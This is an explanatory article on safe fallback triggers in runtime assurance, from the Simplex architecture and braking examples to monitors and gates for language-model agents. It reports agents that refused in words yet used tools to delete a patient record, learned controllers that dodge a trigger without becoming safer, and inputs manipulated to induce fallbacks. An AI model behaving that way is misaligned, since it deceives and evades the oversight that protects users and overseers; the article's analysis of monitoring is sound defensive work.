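# Safe fallback triggers: false alarms, deliberate triggering and learned avoidance

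## What a safe fallback is and how it takes over

A safe fallback is a simple, trusted behaviour that an autonomous system switches to when its main controller seems unsafe. For example, a car may brake, a warehouse robot may stop where it is, a drone may circle, or a machine may alert a person to take over. The condition that starts the fallback is called the trigger, and the system checks it repeatedly while running. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance. They monitor the system in operation and override it when it comes close to danger, instead of proving every component correct before the system goes into use.

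Engineers use safe fallbacks because the most capable controllers often cannot be verified. A neural network trained by trial and error may drive a robot better than any hand-written rule, yet no one can work through every situation it might meet and prove that its response does no harm. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs at most about once per billion flight hours. Learned controllers are often too complex for any rigorous guarantee, so engineers leave the capable controller unverified and add a simple fallback alongside it.

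### Sha's argument for a small core

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued for this in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The accompanying design is the Simplex architecture. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

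Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have verified a slow method, bubble sort, and also have a much faster one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one, but only through an interface that lets it rearrange the items and not add, delete or alter any. A quick pass over the output then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct.

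Controlling a physical machine is harder, because often no one can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the command will keep the machine in states that the simple controller can still handle. The system rejects any command that might lead outside those states and allows all others. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has its own sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

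A more familiar way to make software dependable is to have several teams write it separately and let the versions vote. Sha's objection to that is about money. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides summarising the article, gives the premises: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs cost the most to remove, and every budget is finite. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, turns them into a formula. The probability that a program runs for a time t without failing is

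R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that went into it and k is a constant. Take a component that fails once in ten years on average. It gets through one year with a probability of 90.5%. Now divide the same budget among three versions that vote. Each version has a third of the effort behind it and fails three times as often, and the probability that at least two of them survive the year comes to 83.3%. Spend half the budget on the complex component instead, and half on a backup with a tenth of its complexity, and the probability that at least one of the two still works is 99.6%.

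These figures are illustrative, not measured. The formula is just one that fits the premises. A system running on its backup delivers only the critical functions. The 99.6% also assumes that the two components fail independently and that the switch between them always picks the one that works. According to Foo, Sha conceded that such assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The assumption about the switch matters most here because the switch depends on the trigger.

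### One control cycle

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller is the capable but unverified component, such as a learned policy. The baseline controller is the trusted component that carries out the fallback. The decision module chooses, many times over, which of the two commands the machine. (The vocabulary varies a good deal: other writers speak of primary and backup controllers, or of high-performance and high-assurance ones.)

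The decision module uses a recoverable set: the states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. This set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but which no controller can save. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set more exactly as the largest collection of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is in control.

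A cycle then runs as follows.

1. The advanced controller reads the current state and proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this action would produce by the next cycle.
3. It checks whether the predicted state lies in the recoverable set.
4. If so, the action goes through. If not, the baseline controller's action goes to the machine instead.

This gives a short proof of safety. Suppose the system starts inside the recoverable set. An action that passes the check leaves it inside, because that is what the check tests. If an action fails, the baseline action replaces it and also leaves the system inside, by the definition of the set. The same reasoning applies at every later cycle. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof.

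The proof holds only if the sensors report the true state, the prediction matches what the machine really does, and the decision module and baseline controller run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses the last condition, noting that the original Simplex design protects the machine only against faults in the complex controller.

Engineers have since used the same loop with learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autonomous systems that run on deep learning. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for a delivery robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path along a two-metre pavement. A learned controller steers the robot until the predicted next state falls outside the safe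 region. A classical path-follower then takes over and steers towards a point a little way ahead on the path. In simulation the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as standard methods, but the field tests were only preliminary.

### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

For example, a car might approach a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with full braking at 5 m/s² as its fallback. Phan and colleagues use the same kind of fallback for a small ground rover. The car's stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 m. At this speed, the recoverable set consists of the states with at least 40 m of clear road.

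A trigger at 40 m would still be too late if the decision module only makes a decision every half second. Suppose it checks when the car has 41 m left and does not trigger the fallback. By the next check the car has travelled another 10 m, so it has only 31 m left in which to make a 40 m stop. The trigger therefore has to fire at 50 m, to allow 40 m for stopping and 10 m for the distance travelled between decisions. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique, in which designers shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one time step.

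The 50 m figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the step. A decision module can instead calculate the distance needed for the actual proposal. If the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will travel 10.25 m in the next half second and reach 21 m/s, then need another 44.1 m to stop. That proposal fails the check at any distance below 54.35 m. A proposal to brake gently, at 2 m/s², passes at 45.85 m or more.

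The trigger distance also depends on the brakes. On a wet road, or with worn pads, full braking may give only 4 m/s². The stopping distance then rises to 400/8 = 50 m, and the trigger distance to 60 m. If the designers leave the trigger at 50 m and the brakes are this weak, a car that travels for the full half-second step before braking has 40 m left and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The trigger fires and the baseline controller works as designed, but the recoverable set was calculated for a car with better brakes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical fault can change how a system moves, and that the original Simplex design may then not work for it.

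A careful designer therefore picks 60 m. The extra 10 m protect the car when its brakes are weak, but they can cause needless emergency stops on dry days, when its brakes are fine. Suppose the advanced controller would have held its speed until the car was 55 m from the obstacle and then braked to a smooth stop. The fallback starts first, with an emergency stop that leaves the car as much as 20 m short of the obstacle. This is a false trigger, in which the fallback starts although the main controller would have caused no harm. Moving the trigger to 50 m would prevent these false alarms, but the car would crash on the wet day. The opposite error, a dangerous situation in which the fallback does not start, is a missed trigger, and a trigger that fires too late to help is hardly better. Measuring how well the brakes will grip would reduce both errors, but without that measurement, moving the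 threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

### Where the safe set comes from, and how hard to intervene

Designers can use one formula to determine whether a car on a straight road is in a recoverable state, but for most machines they have to choose between two methods of determining this.

Designers can compute in advance the set of states that the baseline controller can handle. In Sha's 2001 article, this set is an ellipsoid in the space of states. A Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles, guarantees that the system stays inside the ellipsoid once the baseline controller is in charge. Foo describes finding the largest such ellipsoid that fits within the operating limits. Checking whether the system is still inside then takes very little computation during operation. However, Hobbs and colleagues explain that these methods do not scale well to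 complex machines and may produce a set far smaller than the true one. The trigger then fires in every state wrongly left out of the set, although the baseline controller could still have handled it.

Or they can let the system simulate the fallback while it operates. The decision module simulates the baseline controller from the predicted next state and accepts the action if the whole run stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as a standstill. This copes better with changing surroundings and doesn't need a large set computed beforehand. But it needs an accurate forecast, and long forecasts are more sensitive to noise.

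Simulation also reduces the need to trust the baseline controller completely. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021; CPS means cyber-physical systems, or computers that control physical machinery) replaces advance verification of that controller with checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system keeps the most recent recovery plan that passed the safety check. If the baseline controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine follows the saved one to its end. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead keeps several candidate fallbacks ready and checks each proposed command against all of them.

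Designers also have to choose how forcefully to intervene. Simplex switches completely: the advanced controller drives, or the baseline controller does. A safety filter replaces or adjusts single unsafe actions, and in its usual mathematical form it looks for the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies a safety constraint. Hobbs and colleagues derive such a constraint for straight-line motion towards an obstacle. Carried over to the car, with d for the distance left, v for the speed and the tuning constant set to 1 per second, it reads

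acceleration ≤ −5 + (10d − v²)/(2v)

At 20 m/s and 60 m this comes to zero, so the filter forbids the car to speed up and allows everything else. At 50 m it requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it requires the full 5 m/s². (The formula treats control as continuous and leaves out the half-second step.) The passenger feels the car slow gradually, whereas Simplex would have slammed on the brakes. But the filter intervenes earlier and takes more computation. A false trigger is a mild nuisance under a filter, but false triggers may be more frequent.

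### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues note that in the traditional Simplex design, the baseline controller stays in charge forever once it has taken over. A delivery robot that stopped because of a shadow would not finish its delivery. Later designs therefore add reverse switching, which returns control from the fallback to the advanced controller.

Returning control as soon as the trigger condition clears can cause rapid switching between the two controllers, which control engineers call chatter. In the car example, the fallback starts at 50 m and brakes for half a second, slowing the car to 17.5 m/s with 40.6 m left. The trigger distance at that speed is 39.4 m, so the condition has cleared and the advanced controller gets the car back. It holds the car's speed, and half a second later the car has 31.9 m left and the trigger fires again. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators,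 interruptions to on-board components and unhappy passengers among the effects of chatter.

All the remedies make it harder to leave the fallback than to enter it. Phan and colleagues simulate the advanced controller over a set period and return control to it only if it would not set off the trigger in that time. In a simpler variant, they wait until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary. Jäger and colleagues require a minimum time under the fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* returns control only when the system is inside a shrunken copy of the fallback's safe region. Some systems stay in the fallback until a human operator has looked at the problem and released them.

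It is not entirely clear whether chatter is dangerous or merely annoying. Phan and colleagues maintain that the choice of return rule does not affect safety. This holds within the proof above, provided that control never returns while the trigger condition holds, because every action still has to pass the check. Jäger and colleagues warn that fast switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each is stable alone. These claims are compatible, because a machine may swing about inside its recoverable set without ever leaving it. But it then spends much of its time near the edge of the set, where a small error in the model matters most.

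Industrial practice suggests that the problem is manageable. Chemical and similar plants have switched automatically between simple controllers for more than 60 years, and *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026) reports that with proper design the transitions are smooth, usually without an explicit limit on how often the system may switch. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the outputs of the two controllers in changing proportions to avoid sudden transitions. However, a blend is a new action, so the proof covers it only if it passes the same check as any other action.

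### No fallback is safe everywhere

The most common fallback is to stop. In the laboratory where Crenshaw worked, test cars had been colliding because the camera system got their positions wrong. The improved system added a confidence estimate, and a car stopped when its position was uncertain. Stopping works well for small cars in a laboratory, but a full-sized car that stops in the fast lane or on a level crossing makes its situation worse. A fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so designers have it fly in a holding circle, and they give a spacecraft a safe orbit.

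Handing over to a human works if the human is there, is paying attention and has enough time. At 20 m/s, a car travels 100 m in the five seconds a driver might need to take in the situation, twice the distance at which the car in the example had to start braking. A person is not automatically the trusted component, either. Sha's first example of something nobody can verify is a hospital patient with a button that releases more morphine.

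A weaker controller keeps the system working, which the other two fallbacks often don't. Examples are the 747 control laws in the Boeing 777 and the less capable language model that answers when a service flags a request as risky. The user gets a poorer result, and the weaker controller is only safe within its own recoverable set. Monitoring also adds components that can fail and requires more evidence for certification. Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to use a simple controller alone if it can meet their requirements.

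Where that is not possible, the value of the arrangement depends on how often the trigger is wrong, who can fire it, and how a learning agent responds to it. The trigger can fire when there is no danger or fail to fire when there is, and how often it does either depends on how the designers define danger and where they set the margin. Because a monitor reacts to its sensors or inputs, someone who can manipulate those can cause a fallback on purpose, which is called an induced trigger. Hobbs and colleagues list a larger attack surface among the drawbacks of the approach. Phan and colleagues retrain their neural controller while the baseline controller drives, and penalise every action that would have set off the trigger. Their stated main purpose is to make the trigger fire less often. An agent can achieve this by becoming safer, but it can also come to rely on the fallback and do badly without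 it, which is dependence, or learn behaviour that avoids the trigger without reducing the danger.

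## Ways to define an "unexpected" situation

To make a machine fall back when "something unexpected happens", a designer has to choose a condition that the program can check using things it can measure. Engineers use at least five: the machine is about to leave the recoverable set, it has left the conditions it was built for, its inputs look unlike its training data, a prediction fails or several models disagree, or an action breaks a rule. These conditions overlap only partly. For example, a car that drives at a wall exactly as its model predicted is in grave danger even though no prediction has failed. A car may also be perfectly safe when it passes its first hot-air balloon, although the input is unlike its training data.

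### Leaving the recoverable set

The braking example used this definition, with a recoverable set that fits in one formula. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the trigger for machines with more complicated equations. They start from a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that cannot fall below zero while the baseline controller is in charge. The trigger fires when

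ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0, or x lies outside A(u)

Here x is the current state and u is the proposed action. ĥ estimates the value of h one step later, and λ is the largest possible error in that estimate. A(u) is the normal operating range, shrunk by the furthest the state can move in one step, because the error bound only holds inside that range.

Damare and colleagues tested the trigger on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. To see how early the trigger fires, they replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the trigger fired after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. A step lasts 3.2 milliseconds, so the margin was about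 nine milliseconds. When they ran the trained neural network from 100 ordinary starting states in each of three microgrid layouts, the trigger never fired.

This trigger causes very little needless switching, but false triggers are still possible. It fired at about 492 volts, below the limit of 494.4, so a controller that would have let the voltage reach 493 and then lowered it would lose control unnecessarily. Missed triggers come from what the equations leave out. The trigger protects one voltage, so a fault that leaves that voltage normal does not set it off, and the proof assumes a system without noise.

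### Checking a plan instead of a set

Damare and colleagues still needed a baseline controller they could verify. The Black-Box Simplex architecture does not need one, so the fallback can be a neural network or model-predictive control, which solves a new optimisation problem at each step. The architecture builds on the saved recovery plan described earlier. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022) introduced it under that name, and Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues extended it to groups of machines in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*.

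At every step, the decision module checks whether it still has a safe sequence of commands that it has verified. A sequence is permanently safe if the machine can carry it out and then repeat the last command forever, staying within its limits throughout, under every disturbance the model allows.

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a sequence that starts with that command and then tries to reach safety.
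3. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if the system is uncertain, computes all the states it could lead to.
4. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored one stays.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the decision module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the car from the previous section is travelling at 20 m/s with 59 m of clear road. The advanced controller proposes holding that speed for half a second, and the baseline controller adds eight half-second steps of full braking. The whole plan needs 10 + 40 = 50 m, so the decision module accepts it. Half a second later, 49 m remain. Holding speed for another half-second and then braking would again need 50 m, so the decision module rejects the new plan. The car instead follows the rest of the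 old plan, which is the eight steps of braking, and stops with 9 m to spare.

Sheikhi and colleagues prove two theorems about this loop. The safety theorem says that if the system starts with a permanently safe stored sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe one, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output. So the theorem rules out missed triggers, as long as the model is right.

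A decision module that rejects everything would also satisfy this theorem. Robots that start at rest would then simply never move. The transparency theorem deals with this by giving conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control at every step:

- each of its commands leaves some permanently safe sequence available;
- the baseline controller always finds such a sequence if there is one;
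- the decision module always accepts it.

Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions. An optimiser may stop before it finds the safe plan, or a check may run out of time, and either failure causes a false trigger. Even a system that meets the conditions can fall back when hindsight shows it didn't need to, because a plan has to survive every allowed disturbance, including those that never happen.

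Sheikhi and colleagues placed simulated robots around a circle and told each to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of another. With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the group stayed safe by following the stored plan instead. With 12 robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times in one run, and all 12 still reached the opposite side.

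That run looks lucky, because when the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times for each group size, most robots in the larger groups did not arrive. The cause was a rule that all robots had to follow the stored plan if any one of them was at risk. The researchers then tried a less restrictive rule, command blending, in which the decision module puts robots on the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan passes the check.

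| Robots | Reached target, all fall back together | Reached target, with command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Without blending, the 13 robots ended up an average of 31.8 units from their targets, farther than the 20 units at which they would have started on the circle used for the 12-robot run. The fallback pushed robots out of the circle to keep them apart, the advanced controller took over for a few steps, the trigger fired again, and the cycle repeated. Each fallback may have been justified for some pair of robots but was needless for most of the others.

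The same architecture kept 15 simulated F-16 fighters at least 1,500 feet apart as they flew across a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance, and when those networks flew the aircraft directly, two aircraft collided. The decision module accepted a plan only if it ended with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. This test is a convenient check for permanent safety, but it also rejects safe plans that end in a steep turn.

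### Leaving the operational design domain

When a danger has no barrier function, designers often use a list of approved conditions instead, called the operational design domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the test formally. Let W be the set of all situations the system might meet, D the subset of W for which the system is certified, and ŵ the system's estimate of its current situation. The trigger fires when ŵ is not in D.

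In one example, a care robot is told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, which puts it outside the domain, so the robot drops that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still inside the domain if the robot drives slowly, so it slows down and continues.

The sharp boundary of a domain usually doesn't match a sharp change in the world. If the certificate requires 50 lux of light and the corridor has 48, the robot stops, although its cameras probably work about as well as at 50. The opposite error occurs when a resident steps in front of the robot in a bright, approved corridor, and the robot is about to hit someone while still inside its domain. Bensalem and colleagues leave that case to a separate layer that monitors the robot's movements. A faulty light sensor would also cause a missed trigger, because the test uses the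 estimate ŵ and not the real situation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

For a learned controller, it is tempting to define "unexpected" as "unlike anything in training". The trigger fires when

s(x) > τ

where s is a novelty score, such as the distance from the input x to the nearest training example, and τ is a threshold. Bensalem and colleagues point out that such a detector does not determine whether the system is inside its operational design domain. A designer may have certified conditions that the training data happen to lack.

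The microgrid experiments suggest that novelty can be a poor sign of danger. Damare and colleagues trained the network on a narrow range of starting currents and a power setting of 1. They then tested it with starting currents outside that range and, separately, with power settings from 0.2 to 1. With only the solar panels connected, all 100 runs of each test reached the target voltage, though the unfamiliar starting currents slowed the network from 67.5 to 108.7 milliseconds. They also disconnected the diesel generator mid-run, which had never happened in training, and the voltage stayed within tolerance. A strict novelty trigger would have raised a false alarm in nearly all of these runs.

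The same network also failed on inputs very similar to ones it handled safely. Damare and colleagues searched for these adversarial inputs and found eight, six and five in the three layouts, from 100,000 starting states. Each led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and the recoverable-set trigger caught them all. A score based on similarity would have little basis for flagging these inputs, because similar ones are harmless. This is an inference from how the network behaved, since nobody ran a novelty detector on this microgrid, and a more sophisticated score might do better.

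### Disagreement

A monitor can also compare what happened with what the system's own model predicted. If f is the model, the trigger fires when

‖x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t))‖ > ε

that is, when the new state is further than ε from the forecast. With several models, it fires when the largest gap between any two of their answers exceeds ε. This catches some things that the other definitions miss, such as worn brakes that slow a car less than they should.

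But every model is a little wrong all the time. Damare and colleagues simulated their microgrid twice, once in detail and once with simpler equations. With only the solar panels connected, the voltages in the two simulations never differed by more than 0.08%. With all three power sources connected, they differed by 0.12% on average. A trigger set at 0.1% would never have fired with the solar panels alone, but would have fired in a typical run with all three sources, only because the simpler equations ignored the power lines.

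Missed triggers occur when the forecast is correct but the outcome is bad, as with the car that drives at the wall as predicted. When several models vote, they may also all be wrong together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes collective certification of AI agents' planned changes to cloud infrastructure, and describes the assurance as probabilistic and dependent on calibration. Bensalem and colleagues caution that the leading language models share much of their training data and that, in a layered system, they all read the same plan. If that plan is misleading, three approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

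### Breaking a written rule

The last definition needs no model of the world. The trigger fires when an action, together with the actions before it, breaks a written rule, or when a classifier gives a forbidden category a probability above a threshold. Most language-model systems use some form of this definition, including the commercial classifiers discussed later.

One simple rule is to flag an agent as stuck if it makes the same tool call three times in a row. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used this rule in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, a study of language-model agents that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or a program interpreter. In a harmless task, averaging the profits in a file, one agent had the right answer early on but kept recomputing it until it reached the limit of ten turns. The rule catches this, but it would also stop an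 agent that checks three times whether a slow download has finished.

Another task shows how much a trigger's accuracy depends on what it monitors. Yu and colleagues told seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of them refused in words and then used their tools anyway; one agent read the database repeatedly and then tried to run code to remove the record. A trigger based only on the text would have missed all four. Mistral-7B did not refuse but took no unsafe action, so the same trigger would have raised a false alarm. Each model had only one run, and all seven are far behind the models of late 2026, so the proportions mean little, but monitoring only the text would not establish whether newer systems acted safely either.

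Rules can also miss harm that no single action causes. In an example from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), two agents share a budget of $100,000, and neither knows what the other is doing. They each make a purchase at the same moment. Both purchases are within the rules, but together they exceed the budget. The rules may also be incomplete if they have to be extracted from documents. Bensalem and colleagues report that ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, has a recall of 90.1%, so it misses about one rule in ten.

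### When the vehicle is safe and the task fails

All five definitions depend on what counts as harm. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, consider a vehicle that must pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and arrive before its fuel runs out. A command to skip a checkpoint endangers nobody, so an ordinary safety monitor allows it. They require the predicted state for several steps ahead to leave the mission achievable as well as be safe for the vehicle.

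Each method was tested in a driving simulator on 108 runs with injected faulty commands. With no monitor, the vehicle completed 44% of its missions. It also completed 44% with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, which detected none of the mission faults. The combined monitor detected 59% of the mission faults and raised the completion rate to 73%. When Tsai and Hariri repeated the test on a smaller scale with a learned controller, success rose from 28% to 75%.

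Falling back more often did not by itself improve the success rate. A monitor that checked only the mission's current state caused about 30 fallbacks per run, with a success rate of 44%. The combined monitor caused about five fallbacks per run. It did worse when it checked only one or two steps ahead, with more than 15 fallbacks per run and a success rate just over 50%, because it often detected problems too late to save the mission.

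False triggers are harder to judge from this study. On runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands when it looked one step ahead, 8% at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. The drop at eight has no obvious explanation. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six runs per setting, too few to establish a pattern.

The combined monitor failed in 30 runs, and in all 30 the fallback had already started. The fallback was to stay in lane and slow down, which is sensible on an empty road, but 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic. Twenty-four involved a failure of driving safety, and nine involved late or absent detection. A better trigger would therefore have saved some of these missions, but most needed a better fallback.

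### What language-model agents lack

A language-model agent that books travel or edits a database has no equivalent of the equations that predict where a car will be half a second from now. No formula predicts, for example, how an email will affect its reader. Bensalem and colleagues note that shields, which correct a learning agent's unsafe actions, require knowledge of how actions lead to danger, and that the environments of language-model agents do not meet this requirement.

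Agents also have no agreed state space. A car's state is a short list of numbers, and 49 m from a wall is close to 50 m. An agent's state might include its conversation, the files it can reach and what its user wants. Comparing the wording of two instructions doesn't show how close they are, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and entirely different words can express the same one. Bensalem and colleagues report that no one has yet found a suitable measure of distance between behaviours for such systems. Without one, "near the edge of the safe set" has no clear meaning, and designers cannot add a safety margin as they did for the car.

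Often no action is safe in every state. Stopping is usually safe before an agent has done anything, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may leave them split between the old system and the new one. If a weaker model takes over instead, it may not understand what the stronger one was doing.

### How much of the pattern transfers

The more optimistic view is that engineers can learn substitutes for the missing equations and fallback from data. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats AI agent safety as a sequential decision problem, like control, and builds safety filters that work on an agent's internal representation of text. The monitor learns from the actual outcomes of actions, such as collisions, and a learned recovery policy proposes a safe alternative where an ordinary guardrail would only refuse. But the result can only be as reliable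 as the learned monitor.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original architecture for vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained models. The architecture probably transfers most easily to these machines, because they obey physics whatever model steers them. The paper still warns that safety requirements rarely come in a form that a program can check, and that thresholds set by testing are not formal guarantees. It also warns that if the vision system leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, all later reasoning may be valid but still wrong about the street.

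Other researchers borrow the outline of Simplex but say that its proof does not carry over. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that advise industrial plants, has the model propose an action and an independent evaluator decide whether it is admissible, but disclaims Simplex's formal guarantees. Yu and colleagues call adapting such safety designs to language-driven controllers an open question. They proposed a Simplex-style supervisor and replayed their recorded failures through its detection rules, which flagged every case of refusal followed by unsafe action before anything changed. But they had taken those rules from the software that scored the runs, and only one of their four tasks was harmless, so the test provides little evidence about false triggers.

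Bensalem and colleagues go furthest in working out what could replace the proof. They argue that no single monitor is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. A system can check a plan against policy before it looks at the world, but it can only check its surroundings once it has sensed them, and its movements while it moves. They propose one layer for each check. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least

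p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers with a 99% guarantee each give a combined guarantee of only 97%, far short of aviation's one-in-a-billion standard, even allowing for the different units. Even the 99% is hard to establish. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistical methods don't apply, and the measurement has to be repeated for each new model.

Which kind of definition is possible seems to depend more on the task than on whether a language model is involved. For the two agents with the shared budget, everyone can agree on the state, which is the money already spent. A supervisor that sees the total can check each purchase before it goes through and refuse any that would push the total over $100,000, and a refusal leaves the balance unchanged. The Simplex proof then works almost unchanged, at least for the budget. A question about chemistry has no such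 agreed state. The monitor relies on a classifier's score and a threshold, and someone has to decide how many harmless questions to interrupt for each dangerous one it catches.

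## The mathematics of false and missed triggers

A classifier's score only becomes a trigger once someone chooses a threshold, and the best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that the situation is dangerous. If the fallback starts, it costs C_false whenever there was no danger, or (1 − p) × C_false on average. If it does not start, the damage is C_missed whenever the danger was real, or p × C_missed on average. Starting the fallback is cheaper when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, that is, when

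p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

Suppose a needless emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and a crash does 1,000. The threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even if the road is 99.8% likely to be clear. At the threshold, the trigger is wrong 1,000 times for every time it is right, but those needless stops together do only as much harm as the one crash it prevents. If the worst outcome were a scraped bumper, with 10 units of harm, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9%. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that, by the same logic, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

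### When the fallback does harm

The simple rule assumes that a correct trigger costs nothing. Elkan's general version also counts the cost of a correct trigger, C_true, and the threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + C_missed − C_true)

On a motorway, a needless stop might do 50 units of damage, because another car may hit the stopping car from behind. When the danger is real, stopping might only reduce the damage from 1,000 units to 600. The threshold is then 50/450, or 11%. If stopping does as much damage as the hazard, the trigger is not worthwhile however likely the danger is.

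Later effects matter too. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates for language-model agents, which are monitors that allow or block each tool call before it takes effect. Blocking a call may leave a job half done, or the agent may try something else. If Γ is the extra cost that blocking is expected to cause later, compared with allowing, the rule is to block when

p × C_missed − (1 − p) × C_false ≥ Γ

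With the original losses of 1,000 and 1, a Γ of 50 raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 5%. Designers can't estimate Γ from recordings of an agent that ran without a gate, because those recordings don't include the agent's responses to being blocked. Ray therefore ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. One gate stopped 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 other attacks succeeded only when the gate was there. For a stricter gate, the figures were 34 and 5.

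An implantable defibrillator has a trigger with a harsh fallback. It monitors the heartbeat and responds to a dangerously fast rhythm with rapid pacing or an electric shock. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) summarises a randomised trial that compared conventional settings with two that made the device less likely to intervene.

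| Setting | Had an inappropriate treatment | Had an appropriate treatment | Risk of death, relative to conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 21% | 27% | 1 |
| Treats only very fast rhythms | 4% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Waits longer before treating | 6% | 8% | 0.56 |

The 0.45 is statistically significant, but the 0.56 could be due to chance. The more restrictive settings also cut the number of "appropriate" treatments by half or more, without raising the death rate. The likely reason, according to a later review, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, is that many of these rhythms stop by themselves, so even a medically appropriate shock may be unnecessary. A follow-up analysis of the trial, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, linked both inappropriate treatments and appropriate shocks to higher mortality. That link alone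 is weak evidence that treatment causes deaths, since sicker patients may receive more shocks. But sickness doesn't explain the difference in mortality between the groups, because the trial assigned the settings at random.

### Why most triggers are false when danger is rare

Suppose one check in 100,000 occurs during real danger. The monitor detects 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks, it produces on average 0.99 true triggers and about 100 false ones. So about 99% of its triggers are false, even though it is right in 99.9% of checks.

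Better detection hardly changes this. A monitor that caught every danger would still produce 100 false triggers for each true one. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the number to 10.

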